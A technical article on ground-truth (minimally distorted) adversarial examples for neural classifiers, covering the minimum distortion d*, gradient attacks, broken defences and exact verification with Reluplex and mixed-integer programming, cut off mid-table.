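# Ground-truth adversarial examples: measuring attacks and safe-radius estimates against the nearest misclassified input

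## What is a ground-truth adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from a normal one but that a classifier, usually a neural network, labels wrongly. A ground-truth adversarial example is the nearest such input to the original, with a proof that no misclassified input is closer, up to a stated tolerance. Researchers use its distance from the original to measure how far off two kinds of program are. Attacks search for adversarial examples, but the ones they find may not be the nearest. Other programs certify that an input is safe within some radius, but that radius tends to be smaller than the true limit.

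"Ground truth" here means a reference value for a measurement, and the reference is an input that the classifier gets wrong. The phrase can mislead because in most of machine learning it means the correct label of a data point.

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) give a typical adversarial example in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. A network trained on traffic signs classifies an image as "go right or straight", but after a change of Euclidean length 0.88 it classifies the image as "go left or straight". This shows that a change of 0.88 is enough to change this image's classification, but a smaller change, such as 0.5, might also be enough. Wu and colleagues point out that finding an adversarial example gives only a loose upper bound on the distance to the nearest one.

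### Labels, targets and distances

A classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. In a neural network, the raw scores are called logits, and a final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities without changing their order. The classifier therefore divides the input space into regions with one label each, separated by surfaces called decision boundaries. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) starts from this picture. An input's margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the other labels. The margin is positive where the classifier is correct, negative where it is wrong, and zero on the boundary between the two.

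A targeted attack looks for an input that gets one particular wrong label, such as a handwritten 7 that the network classifies as a 1. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes untargeted attacks as a more efficient and often less accurate way of running a targeted attack on every wrong label and keeping the closest result. Likewise, with ten digits, the true untargeted distance is the smallest of the nine true targeted distances.

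"Near" also needs a definition, and the literature mostly uses four distances. L0 counts the coordinates that differ, L1 adds up the sizes of the differences, L2 is straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest single difference. Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the distance used. Take an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and put the pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in L∞, 2.8 in L2, 78.4 in L1 and 784 in L0. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 in all four. So the overall shift is the smaller change under L∞ and the larger one under the other three. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which distance is best, and remark that none measures human perception perfectly. A ground-truth adversarial example is the nearest one under a named distance, and the nearest under another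 distance may be a quite different image.

### The largest safe ball

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Ground-Truth Adversarial Examples*, define the object directly. Of all the inputs that the network labels differently from x, they take the one closest to x under the chosen distance; call it x′. Every input closer to x than x′ then has the same label as x. The distance from x to x′ is the minimum distortion, or d* for short:

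d*(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : label(x′) ≠ label(x) }

The infimum (inf) is the largest number that no distance in the set falls below. If the set has a smallest distance, the infimum is that distance. Zhao (2026) gives the same formula in *From Approximation to Emergence* and calls it the "local robust radius".

Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, come at this number from the inside. They take all inputs whose distance from x is less than some radius r, which makes a ball around x, and they call it a safe norm ball if every input in it gets the same label as x. The maximum safe radius is the largest r for which the ball is still safe. (The "ball" is round only under L2. Under L∞ it is a cube, and under L1 a diamond standing on its tip.)

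For L1, L2 and L∞, the maximum safe radius equals d*. By the definition of d*, no input inside a ball of radius r has another label if r is at most d*. If r is any larger, some differently labelled input lies closer than r, so the ball is not safe.

Suppose the network classifies x correctly. If a safe ball around x has a radius below d*, every input on its surface is correctly labelled, because it is closer to x than d*. Even on the largest safe ball, most of the surface is normally correctly labelled. No point on that surface can lie strictly inside a region with another label, because the scores vary continuously, so some slightly closer input would also have that label and d* would be smaller than it is. Any misclassified input on the surface must therefore lie exactly on a decision boundary. A round ball touches a flat boundary at a single point, and that point is the ground-truth adversarial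 example.

An input can have more than one ground-truth adversarial example. The ball around the input may touch two boundaries on opposite sides, or, if the ball is a cube, a whole face may lie flat against the boundary. All of these examples are at the same distance d* from the input.

A targeted search looks for the nearest input with one chosen label. If that label is 1, the ball reaching to the nearest such input contains no other input labelled 1, but it may well contain some labelled 4, so it is safe only with respect to label 1. Carlini and colleagues ran nine targeted searches for each image, one per target label. The average of those nine distances is larger than the average untargeted d* whenever some targets lie farther away than others.

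Every misclassified input lies at distance d* or more, so the attack distance, which is the distance to the example an attack found, is never less than d*. Zhao defines a certificate as a proof that the label stays the same under every change up to a certain size. This size is the certified radius, and it is never more than d*. An attack's overshoot is the amount by which its distance exceeds d*, divided by d*.

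### The name

Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill used the term as the title of their paper in September 2017. In February 2018 they retitled it "Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples" and changed the wording of the text to match. "The distance to the ground truth" became the distance to "the minimally distorted adversarial examples", often in sentences that were otherwise the same.

The newer name is more descriptive, and related wording caught on. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call the distance "minimum adversarial distortion" and credit Carlini's group with the notion. Ruan and colleagues still use the old name in 2018, with the same credit, and explain in a footnote that they mean images "at the boundary of a safe norm ball". Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because a tiny safe ball also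 has a boundary and no image on that boundary is misclassified. The footnote makes sense if the ball is the largest safe one and the image is a point where it touches the region with another label.

### Ties, and which label counts

On a decision boundary, two labels have exactly the same score, and authors differ on whether such an input is misclassified. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) require only that some other label score at least as high as the original one, so a tie counts as a successful attack. Tjeng and colleagues aren't quite consistent. They describe a network as robust if the true label's probability exceeds every other label's, which a tie violates. But their formula for an adversarial example requires the true label to score strictly less than another, so a tie doesn't count as adversarial.

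Under the strict reading, no nearest misclassified input exists, because for any adversarial example there is another half as far beyond the boundary. The distance d* is still well defined, because it is an infimum and comes out the same whether or not the boundary itself counts. In practice, people step a little past the boundary to be sure of the label. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the example of making the computed perturbation 2% longer. Carlini and colleagues stop their search once they have the distance to within 0.001, and at that resolution ties hardly matter.

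They do matter under L0, where distances are whole numbers. If changing t pixels can alter the label and changing t − 1 cannot, then d* is t, but the largest number of pixels that can safely change is t − 1. Ruan and colleagues' formal definition uses "less than r", which would make the maximum safe radius t, but their procedure reports t − 1, the more natural reading of a safe radius. The maximum safe radius is therefore one less than the minimum distortion, but only under L0.

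A larger disagreement is over which label x′ must not have. Ruan and colleagues, like Carlini's group, look for the nearest input whose label differs from the network's own label for x. Tjeng and colleagues, and Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, look for the nearest input whose label differs from the true label of x. The two distances are the same if the network classifies x correctly. If it doesn't, the true-label distance is 0, because x is already misclassified, while the own-label distance is still positive, and the nearest change of label might even correct the mistake.

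This affects averages over a test set. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, the easiest targeted attack needs a change of 0 in the other 20% of cases. The small digit network of Carlini and colleagues is right on 97% of test images, so about 3% of the entries in a true-label average would be zero. An own-label average would have no zeros, but about 3% of its entries would measure how stable the network's mistakes are, which few people want a robustness figure to include. Starting only from correctly classified inputs avoids both problems.

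Both conventions assume that x and x′ have the same true label, which is reasonable when the distance between them is small. Wu and colleagues' diagram of the maximum safe radius shows two curves, the boundary the network learned and the real one, and adversarial examples tend to lie where the two differ.

Finally, x′ must be a legitimate input. Tjeng and colleagues include this restriction in the definition, which for images means that every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. The restriction can increase d* or leave an input with no adversarial example.

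### The linear case

For a linear classifier with two labels the distance has an exact formula. Such a classifier computes w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and gives one label if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. The decision boundary is the flat surface where w·x + b = 0. With distance measured in Lp, the formula in Zhao's monograph is

d*(x) = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

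The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the distance. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are duals of each other. Hölder's inequality implies that a change of Lp size ε can shift the score w·x by at most ε·‖w‖q, and some change of that size achieves the full shift. The score has to shift by |w·x + b| to reach the boundary, so the smallest sufficient ε is |w·x + b|/‖w‖q.

With w = (3, 4), b = −10 and x = (1, 1), the score is 3 + 4 − 10 = −3, so it has to rise by 3 to reach 0.

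| Distance | Dual norm of w | d* | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | 0.6 | (1.36, 1.48) |
| L∞ | 7 | 3/7, about 0.43 | (10/7, 10/7) |
| L1 | 4 | 0.75 | (1, 1.75) |

The contact point depends on which distance is used. Under L2, the best move is at right angles to the boundary. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives it as −f(x)·w/‖w‖², where f(x) is the score, which here is (0.36, 0.48). Under L∞, both coordinates move by the full amount, because once the first has moved, moving the second as far doesn't increase the distance. Under L1, only the coordinate with the largest weight moves. The formula doesn't extend to L0, but the L1 solution reaches the boundary by changing one coordinate, so the L0 distance is 1.

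If both coordinates had to stay between 0 and 1, as pixels do, no valid input could score higher than (1, 1), which scores −3. This input would then have no adversarial example under any of the four distances.

With more than two labels, the region of inputs that share the label of x is a convex polyhedron, an intersection of half-spaces, one for each rival label. *DeepFool* computes the distance to the boundary of each half-space and takes the smallest.

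### A network with two ReLUs

Neural networks aren't linear, but many of them are linear in pieces. The usual building block is the ReLU, the function max(x, 0), which is flat on one side of zero and a straight line on the other. Two of them are enough to make the linear formula fail. Consider a network with a single number x between 0 and 1 as its input and the margin

g(x) = 1.125 − 2.5·ReLU(x − 0.45) − 7.5·ReLU(0.45 − x).

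At most one of the two ReLUs is active at any x. The margin peaks at x = 0.45 and falls by 2.5 per unit to the right and 7.5 per unit to the left. It crosses zero at 0.3 and 0.9, and inputs between these two points get the correct label.

At x = 0.5, the margin is 1 and its slope is −2.5, so the margin shrinks as x grows, and the linear formula puts the boundary at a distance of 1/2.5 = 0.4. There is a boundary at that distance, at x = 0.9, but the one at x = 0.3 is only 0.2 away. So d* is 0.2, and the ground-truth adversarial example is x = 0.3. An attack that follows the slope ends with an attack distance of 0.4, which overshoots d* by 100%.

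The largest safe ball around 0.5 is the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. Its surface is just those two points, and 0.7 is well on the correct side, with a margin of 0.5.

A search that goes downhill from 0.5 moves right, away from the nearer boundary, because the margin to the left rises from 1 to 1.125 before it falls steeply. This happens only for inputs between 0.45 and 0.6, which make up a quarter of the correctly classified ones. At exactly 0.6, both boundaries are 0.3 away, so the input has two ground-truth examples. Everywhere else, the downhill direction leads to the nearer boundary.

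We can also compute a crude certificate for the input 0.5. The margin is 1 at this input and never changes faster than 7.5 per unit, so it can't reach zero within a distance of 1/7.5, or about 0.133. This is the certified radius, compared with a true distance of 0.2 and an attack distance of 0.4.

### The standard attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on the correct label. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each input coordinate. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, moving every coordinate by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the best possible change of L∞ size ε for a linear score, and the method rests on the hypothesis that neural networks behave nearly linearly.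 In the two-ReLU network, the method moves the input from 0.5 to 0.5 + ε and succeeds only when ε exceeds 0.4.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats small steps of this kind and moves the point back into a fixed ball around x whenever a step takes it outside. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, present it as the more powerful multi-step version of the fast gradient method; others call it the basic iterative method. With a radius of 0.25 in the two-ReLU network, PGD moves from 0.5 to 0.75, where the margin is still 0.375, and stays there. It misses the adversarial examples in the ball, since every input from 0.25 up to 0.3 is misclassified. An attack's miss rate is the share of inputs with an adversarial example inside the radius for which it finds none. Random starting points help because 40% of the points in that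 ball lie to the left of the peak, and from any of them PGD moves toward the misclassified inputs.

The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the distance to x plus a constant c times a penalty, without fixing a radius. The penalty is the amount by which the target label's logit trails the highest other logit, or zero once the target leads. In the two-ReLU network with c = 1, this sum is 1 at the start, 0.4 at the right boundary and 0.2 at the left boundary, so its minimum is the ground truth. But the sum rises to 1.175 on the way to the left boundary, so a search that only goes downhill ends at the right boundary instead.

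DeepFool is an attack based on the linear formula. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. Starting from 0.5, it reaches 0.9 in one step.

Carlini and colleagues found humps like this one in a real network, their small digit classifier. In the most extreme cases they examined, gradient descent had begun by moving away from the ground truth for most target labels and had ended in a worse local minimum. When they first took a small step from the original image towards the ground truth, descent reached it much more often. In the two-ReLU network, a step of just over 0.05 to the left has the same effect. However, choosing this step requires already knowing where the nearest misclassified input lies.

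## Why can an attack not be judged by its own results?

An attack that ends at 0.9 in the two-ReLU network has found a real adversarial example, but its output doesn't show that a nearer one lies at 0.3. An attack that finds nothing is even less informative. PGD with a radius of 0.25 and no random start fails on this network, and it would fail in the same way on a network with no misclassified input inside that radius.

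A successful attack proves that a network has a weakness, but a failed one could equally mean that the network is robust or that the attack is weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker therefore needs only one working method to break a defence (any change to a network or its training meant to make it harder to fool), while the defender has to show that no method works. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) makes the same point in logical terms, describing claims about defences as implicitly universal and claims about attacks as only existential.

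A weak attack can even put two defences in the wrong order. Suppose a team runs one attack on the same image against two defended networks, A and B (the numbers are invented):

| Network | Attack distance | True distance d* | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.09 | 11% |
| B | 0.15 | 0.08 | 88% |

A is the more robust network, even though B has the larger attack distance. Both attack distances are correct as upper bounds. The mistake is to compare them as if the attack overshot equally on both networks. The order can flip only if the overshoot on B is more than 12.5%, because only then does B's attack distance exceed 0.09, the lowest value that A's could have. A defence that hinders the attack without making the network more robust produces this pattern.

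Something similar happened with two real MNIST networks. Madry's group had trained one on adversarial examples generated by PGD (adversarial training), and Kolter and Wong had trained the other with a method that also yields certificates. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) ran several attacks on both in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for which they tried up to 96 settings, gave median L2 distances of 3.24 for Madry's network and 2.78 for the other, so Madry's looked more robust. Brendel's own attack, which starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original, gave 1.15 and 1.62, reversing the order. All four numbers are upper bounds, so a later attack could reverse the order again.

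### The record of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness, without a certificate, against attackers who know everything about the network. Seven relied on what the team called obfuscated gradients, which leave an attack without a usable slope to follow. The team got past six of these defenses completely and one partially. Four of the seven had 0% accuracy under attack, not counting the adversarial training that some papers had added. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017), the retitled version of the ground-truth paper, cites these failures as a reason to turn to formal proof.

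A defence can stop an attack without moving any adversarial examples. Suppose we add a step to the two-ReLU network that first rounds the input to the nearest multiple of 0.2. Inputs between 0.3 and 0.7 then become 0.4 or 0.6, and the margin is 0.75 at both, so the slope is zero around 0.5 and a gradient attack has no direction to move in. But inputs just below 0.3 round to 0.2 and inputs just above 0.9 round to 1, both of which the network misclassifies, so the boundaries haven't moved and d* is still 0.2. If the attacker ignores the rounding when computing the slope, the search moves again and reaches one of the two boundaries. Athalye and colleagues developed a general version of this method.

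After that, researchers increasingly tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr's team then circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences it tested from leading conferences. The team had chosen papers that illustrated different ideas, so the result does not estimate a failure rate for the whole field. But its attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known tools, and no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Some of the original attacks had optimised an objective so poorly matched to misclassification that even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find a misclassified input.

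An attack can also fail because of a software bug or rounding error. Sabre, a defence accepted at the security conference IEEE S&P in 2024, reportedly cut the success rate of the best attacks from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) notes that its reported accuracy was also higher under attack than without one, which should have been a warning. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) traced the result to a bug in the evaluation code. Changing one line reduced the accuracy to 0%. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), undefended networks that read voting ballots resisted attack because their outputs were so confident that the gradients rounded to zero in floating-point arithmetic.

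AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that many researchers treat as the standard test, overestimated the robustness of a defence studied in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The defence pairs every real label with a dummy label and counts the dummy as the real one. An ordinary attack lowers the score of the correct label, but the network then predicts the paired dummy, so the final answer is still correct. DAWA lowers both scores. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the defended network's accuracy within an L∞ radius of 8/255 was 58.61% under AutoAttack and 29.52% under DAWA. Running four attacks didn't help because AutoAttack's objective doesn't account for the dummy label.

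Some defences have held up. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for adversarial training, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, though it reduces accuracy and is hard to scale. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports extensive adaptive attacks on a defence that compresses and reconstructs an image before classifying it. The version with the most realistic reconstructions lost little accuracy under these attacks. But failed attacks can't settle whether this defence will hold up, as adversarial training has, or be broken later, as others were.

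A failing attack sometimes shows signs of failing. Athalye and colleagues list five, including a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, and random sampling that finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Random sampling would reveal PGD's failure in the two-ReLU network, because a tenth of the ball of radius 0.25 is misclassified. In a ball with 784 dimensions, the misclassified share can be so small that 100,000 samples all miss it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers have come to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although they don't cover every case. Reassuring signs can also mislead. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) concerns a defence that had done well against AutoAttack. The changes that fooled it also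 looked meaningful to people, which suggested that its gradients were usable. Its robustness was still overstated, because the attacks relied on misleading gradients.

### What to compare an attack with

An attack's result must therefore be compared with something outside the attack, such as another attack's result, a certified radius or the exact distance. For network B above, where the attack distance was 0.15, suppose a second attack finds an example at 0.10 and a certificate covers a radius of 0.04.

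| Reference for B | Value | What it implies about the first attack's overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Second attack | 0.10 | at least 50% |
| Certified radius | 0.04 | at most 275% |
| Exact distance | 0.08 | 87.5% |

A second attack is the reference that takes the least computation, and it works on networks of any size. If it finds a nearer adversarial example, the first attack was weak. But both attacks may miss the same nearer examples, so the comparison can never show that an attack is good.

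A certified radius limits how far the attack distance can exceed the true minimum distance, and it holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. If the radius equals the attack distance, both are exact. Usually the attack distance is larger, and it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the certificate. On the small MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested, the best certified L∞ radius was less than half the true minimum distance.

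Certificates can also rank networks wrongly. Tjeng and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger network, both trained with Kolter and Wong's method, at a radius of 0.3. Earlier certificates guaranteed only that the error under attack was at most 35.03% for the smaller network and 41.98% for the larger one. Their own complete verifier showed that the error was 25.79% for the smaller network and between 24.12% and 24.19% for the larger, so the larger network was slightly more robust despite its much worse certificate. The PGD attack had found errors of 22.70% and 19.70%, which rank the two networks correctly.

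The exact distance to the nearest misclassified input makes it possible to tell a weak attack from a robust network. Carlini and colleagues call this distance an "absolute measurement" of a defence's usefulness, one that holds whatever attack comes later. But it applies only to the network, inputs and norm measured, and their network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They argue that a defence that is ineffective on a large dataset will probably also be ineffective on a small one, where exact distances can show that it fails, but they acknowledge that success on a small network doesn't guarantee success at a larger scale.

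### One radius, or a distance for each input

Many benchmarks fix a radius and report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly when an attack may move them that far. Even with perfect attacks, this is less informative than the distances d*, which determine the robust accuracy at every radius but can't be recovered from the robust accuracy at a single radius. Suppose that d* is 0.11 for every image on network C, while on network D it is 0.05 for half the images and 0.50 for the rest. At a radius of 0.10, robust accuracy is 100% for C and 50% for D. At 0.12, it is 0% for C and still 50% for D.

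Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that the choice of radius changes how real networks rank. They used AutoAttack to rank networks at radii other than the standard ones in RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Under L2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places. Under L∞, all ten networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, moved by at least two.

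A fixed radius also hides overshoot. With a radius of 0.20, the attack succeeds on both A and B and looks perfect, but with 0.12 it misses B. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD is far more likely to miss when an input's true distance is close to the radius, so a fixed-radius test mostly measures how the attack performs on such inputs.

A fixed radius has practical advantages, though. The verifier only has to answer a yes-or-no question, which is easier than finding the minimum distance to a misclassified input, and if an application dictates the radius, that answer may be enough.

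### Is a varied pool of attacks enough?

There is a good case for doing without the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. People who run a real system have to worry about attacks that somebody can carry out. An adversarial example that no known search can find does little harm, however close it is to the original input. The exact distance is also unavailable for most of the networks they use, whereas they can run a varied pool of attacks on all of them, and one attack may succeed where another fails.

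Substantial evidence supports this view. Brendel and colleagues report that by 2019, outside attacks had only slightly lowered the measured accuracy of Madry's adversarially trained networks under attack, from the claimed 89.62% to 88.42% on MNIST and from 47.04% to 44.71% on CIFAR-10. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes an automated search for adaptive attacks on 24 defences. On 14 of them, the attacks it found were about as strong as AutoAttack or somewhat stronger.

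Even the measurements of Carlini and colleagues can support using a pool of attacks. On the 35 cases that they solved exactly for both networks, the average L∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 for an ordinary network to 0.165 for an adversarially trained one, a factor of 4.2. The Carlini–Wagner attack alone would have given 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3, which would have led to the same judgement of the defence.

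However, the attack gave the right factor only because it overshot by about the same amount on both networks, which no one could have known without the exact distances. On the other ten defences, the automated search found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did. Attackers can also study a defence after its developers have finished testing it, as Yu's team did with the dummy labels.

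Scionis and colleagues offer the best recent evidence for pools. They selected combinations of attacks on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, where the combinations came almost as close to the full pool's best results as they had on the first 17. But all 30 networks were adversarially trained, so the test doesn't cover new kinds of defence. The full pool's best result, which benchmarks such as AttackBench also use as their standard, is only an upper bound. A pool seems a reasonable basis for comparing adversarially trained networks, but a poor one for accepting a new kind of defence.

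The two sides disagree about how much overshoot varies between defences. Researchers could measure this by fixing a pool of attacks and running it on networks small enough to solve exactly, including defences that appeared after they fixed the pool. If the overshoot is small and roughly equal across defences, exact distances add little to a comparison. If it differs between defences by more than their true distances do, the pool's rankings are unreliable. Researchers would also have to repeat the test on larger networks, because a pool that is nearly exact on 100 neurons may not be on a million. Where exact computation is impossible, a certified radius close to the pool's best distance would be evidence that the pool is accurate, while a later attack that found much nearer examples would be evidence that it is not.

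## How is the nearest misclassified input found and proved?

A ground truth is an adversarial example together with a proof that no other lies closer to the original input. An attack can find the example but can't provide the proof, because it tries only some of the infinitely many inputs within that distance.

The proof comes from a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example within a chosen radius or proves that there is none. Incomplete verifiers are faster but may fail to decide, because they use an over-approximation of the network's outputs, a set that contains every output the network can produce for inputs within that radius and usually some that it can't. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states that an incomplete verifier may return "unknown" but never certifies a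 property that doesn't hold.

The exact methods below all rely on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. If we knew which ReLUs were on and off at the nearest misclassified input, we could treat the network as a linear function and find that input by ordinary linear optimisation. Because we don't know, the methods have to deal with many possible combinations, and they differ mainly in how they avoid going through all of them.

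### Bisection

Carlini and colleagues look for the nearest input that gets one chosen wrong label. They first run the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the distance to the example it finds becomes the initial upper limit on the true distance. The lower limit starts at 0. They then run Reluplex, a complete verifier, at the midpoint of the two limits to determine whether any input within that distance gets the chosen label. If Reluplex finds one, that input's distance becomes the new upper limit. If Reluplex proves that there is none, the midpoint becomes the new lower limit. Either result removes at least half of the range. They repeat this until the gap between the limits is below 0.001, then report the upper limit and the example at that distance.

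The two-ReLU network from the first section illustrates the procedure. The input is 0.5, the network misclassifies everything below 0.3 and above 0.9, and d* is 0.2. Suppose DeepFool moves toward the boundary at 0.9 and overshoots it by 2% of the distance, so the attack distance is 0.408. Suppose also that a tie counts as misclassified.

| Call | Radius | Inputs covered | Answer | Limits on d* afterwards |
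|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.296 to 0.704 | example at 0.3 | 0 and 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | none | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.65 | none | 0.15 and 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.175 | 0.325 to 0.675 | none | 0.175 and 0.2 |

The search stops after nine calls, with limits of 0.1992 and 0.2. In this run the first call finds the ground-truth example, and the other eight only prove that nothing is nearer. A verifier may return any misclassified input in the ball, so if the first answer had been 0.297, later calls would also have had to lower the upper limit. No valid answer to the first call lies on the right, where the gradient attacks end up, because the boundary at 0.9 is outside the ball.

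Starting from a closer adversarial example reduces the number of calls needed. On the ordinary network that Carlini and colleagues tested, the average attack distance was 0.063 under L∞ and 7.55 under L1. From those distances, narrowing the gap to 0.001 takes at most 6 calls under L∞ and 13 under L1.

L1 also makes each call harder. Under L∞, "within distance δ" just means that each pixel stays between two limits, which a linear solver handles easily. The L1 distance is a sum of absolute values, and an absolute value isn't linear. Reluplex accepted only linear constraints and ReLUs, so Carlini and colleagues rewrote other functions in terms of ReLUs:

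max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y

|x| = max(x, −x) = ReLU(2x) − x

In the first formula, the ReLU adds the difference if x is larger and nothing otherwise. In the second, x = −3 gives 0 + 3 = 3 and x = 3 gives 6 − 3 = 3. Every pixel needs its own absolute value, and so its own ReLU. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the encoding adds 784 ReLUs to a network that has fewer than 100.

Many of the searches ran out of time. Carlini and colleagues ran 90 searches for each combination of network and distance, using ten images with nine target labels each. On the ordinary network, 38 searches finished under L∞ and 6 under L1. On the adversarially trained network, 81 finished under L∞ and 64 under L1. For each unfinished search, they recorded the last upper limit, which is a valid attack distance but not a ground truth.

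### How Reluplex answers one question

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear constraints. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and the rest of the network by linear equations. The simplex method lets variables temporarily go outside their bounds and repairs one violation at a time. Reluplex also lets a ReLU's output variable temporarily differ from the correct output for its input variable, and repairs those violations too.

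For example, the first call in the table searches for an input x between 0.296 and 0.704 with a margin of at most 0. (This account omits the algebra that the simplex method uses to decide which variables it may change.) If p and q are the outputs of the two ReLUs, the margin is 1.125 − 2.5p − 7.5q. At x = 0.5, p is 0.05, q is 0 and the margin is 1, which is too large. Raising q to 0.133 lowers the margin to 0, but the second ReLU's output is then wrong, because its input is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 and it should output 0. Moving x to 0.317 raises that input to 0.133, which fixes the second ReLU. The first ReLU now has a negative input, so p has to fall to 0, and the margin rises to 0.125. Another round of repairs ends at q = 0.15 and x = 0.3, where both ReLU outputs are correct and the margin is 0.

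If the repairs had begun with p instead of q, they would have pushed x towards 0.9, outside the ball, and the next repair would have pushed it back. To avoid repeating such repairs endlessly, Katz and colleagues count the repairs to each ReLU. At the fifth repair, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.

A positive lower bound on the margin proves that a ball contains no adversarial example. In the second call, x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so p is at most 0.15 and q at most 0.05. The margin is therefore at least 1.125 − 0.375 − 0.375 = 0.375, so the network misclassifies nothing in the ball. In the third call, x lies between 0.35 and 0.65, and the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.125, which is inconclusive. The bound is too low because it combines the largest p with the largest q, although no input produces both. Splitting the interval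 at 0.45 fixes this. If x is at least 0.45, q is 0 and the margin is at least 0.625. If x is at most 0.45, p is 0 and the margin is at least 0.375. The margin is positive in both cases, so this ball contains no adversarial example either.

A program that split on all n ReLUs would have to check 2^n cases. Reluplex usually needs far fewer, because each split narrows the ranges of other variables and often settles other ReLUs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. Reluplex can also undo several splits at once. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but follows from the fifth, the program undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

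The main test used 45 networks for collision avoidance in unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs and only five inputs. Proving one property on 41 of them took an average of about 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours per network. That is slow, but far fewer splits than checking all 2^300 on/off combinations of the ReLUs, a number with 91 digits.

### Distance as the objective

Tjeng and colleagues wrote the problem as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their software, MIPVerify, minimises the distance directly, so one run returns d* and the nearest example without bisection.

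Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and z is known to lie between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always on and y = z. If u is at most 0, it is always off and y = 0. Otherwise the ReLU is unstable, meaning it may be on for some inputs in the region under study and off for others. Each unstable ReLU gets four linear constraints and a binary variable a, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off.

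| Constraint | With a = 0 | With a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |
| y ≥ z | y ≥ z | y ≥ z |
| y ≤ u·a | y ≤ 0 | y ≤ u (no effect) |
| y ≤ z − l(1 − a) | y ≤ z − l (no effect) | y ≤ z |

The constraints make y exactly equal to max(z, 0). When a = 0, they require y = 0 and z ≤ 0. When a = 1, they require y = z and z ≥ 0.

For the two-ReLU network, let x′ be the changed input, anywhere between 0 and 1. Both ReLUs are unstable over that range.

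| | First ReLU | Second ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Input z | x′ − 0.45 | 0.45 − x′ |
| l and u | −0.45 and 0.55 | −0.55 and 0.45 |
| Constraint 1 | y₁ ≥ 0 | y₂ ≥ 0 |
| Constraint 2 | y₁ ≥ x′ − 0.45 | y₂ ≥ 0.45 − x′ |
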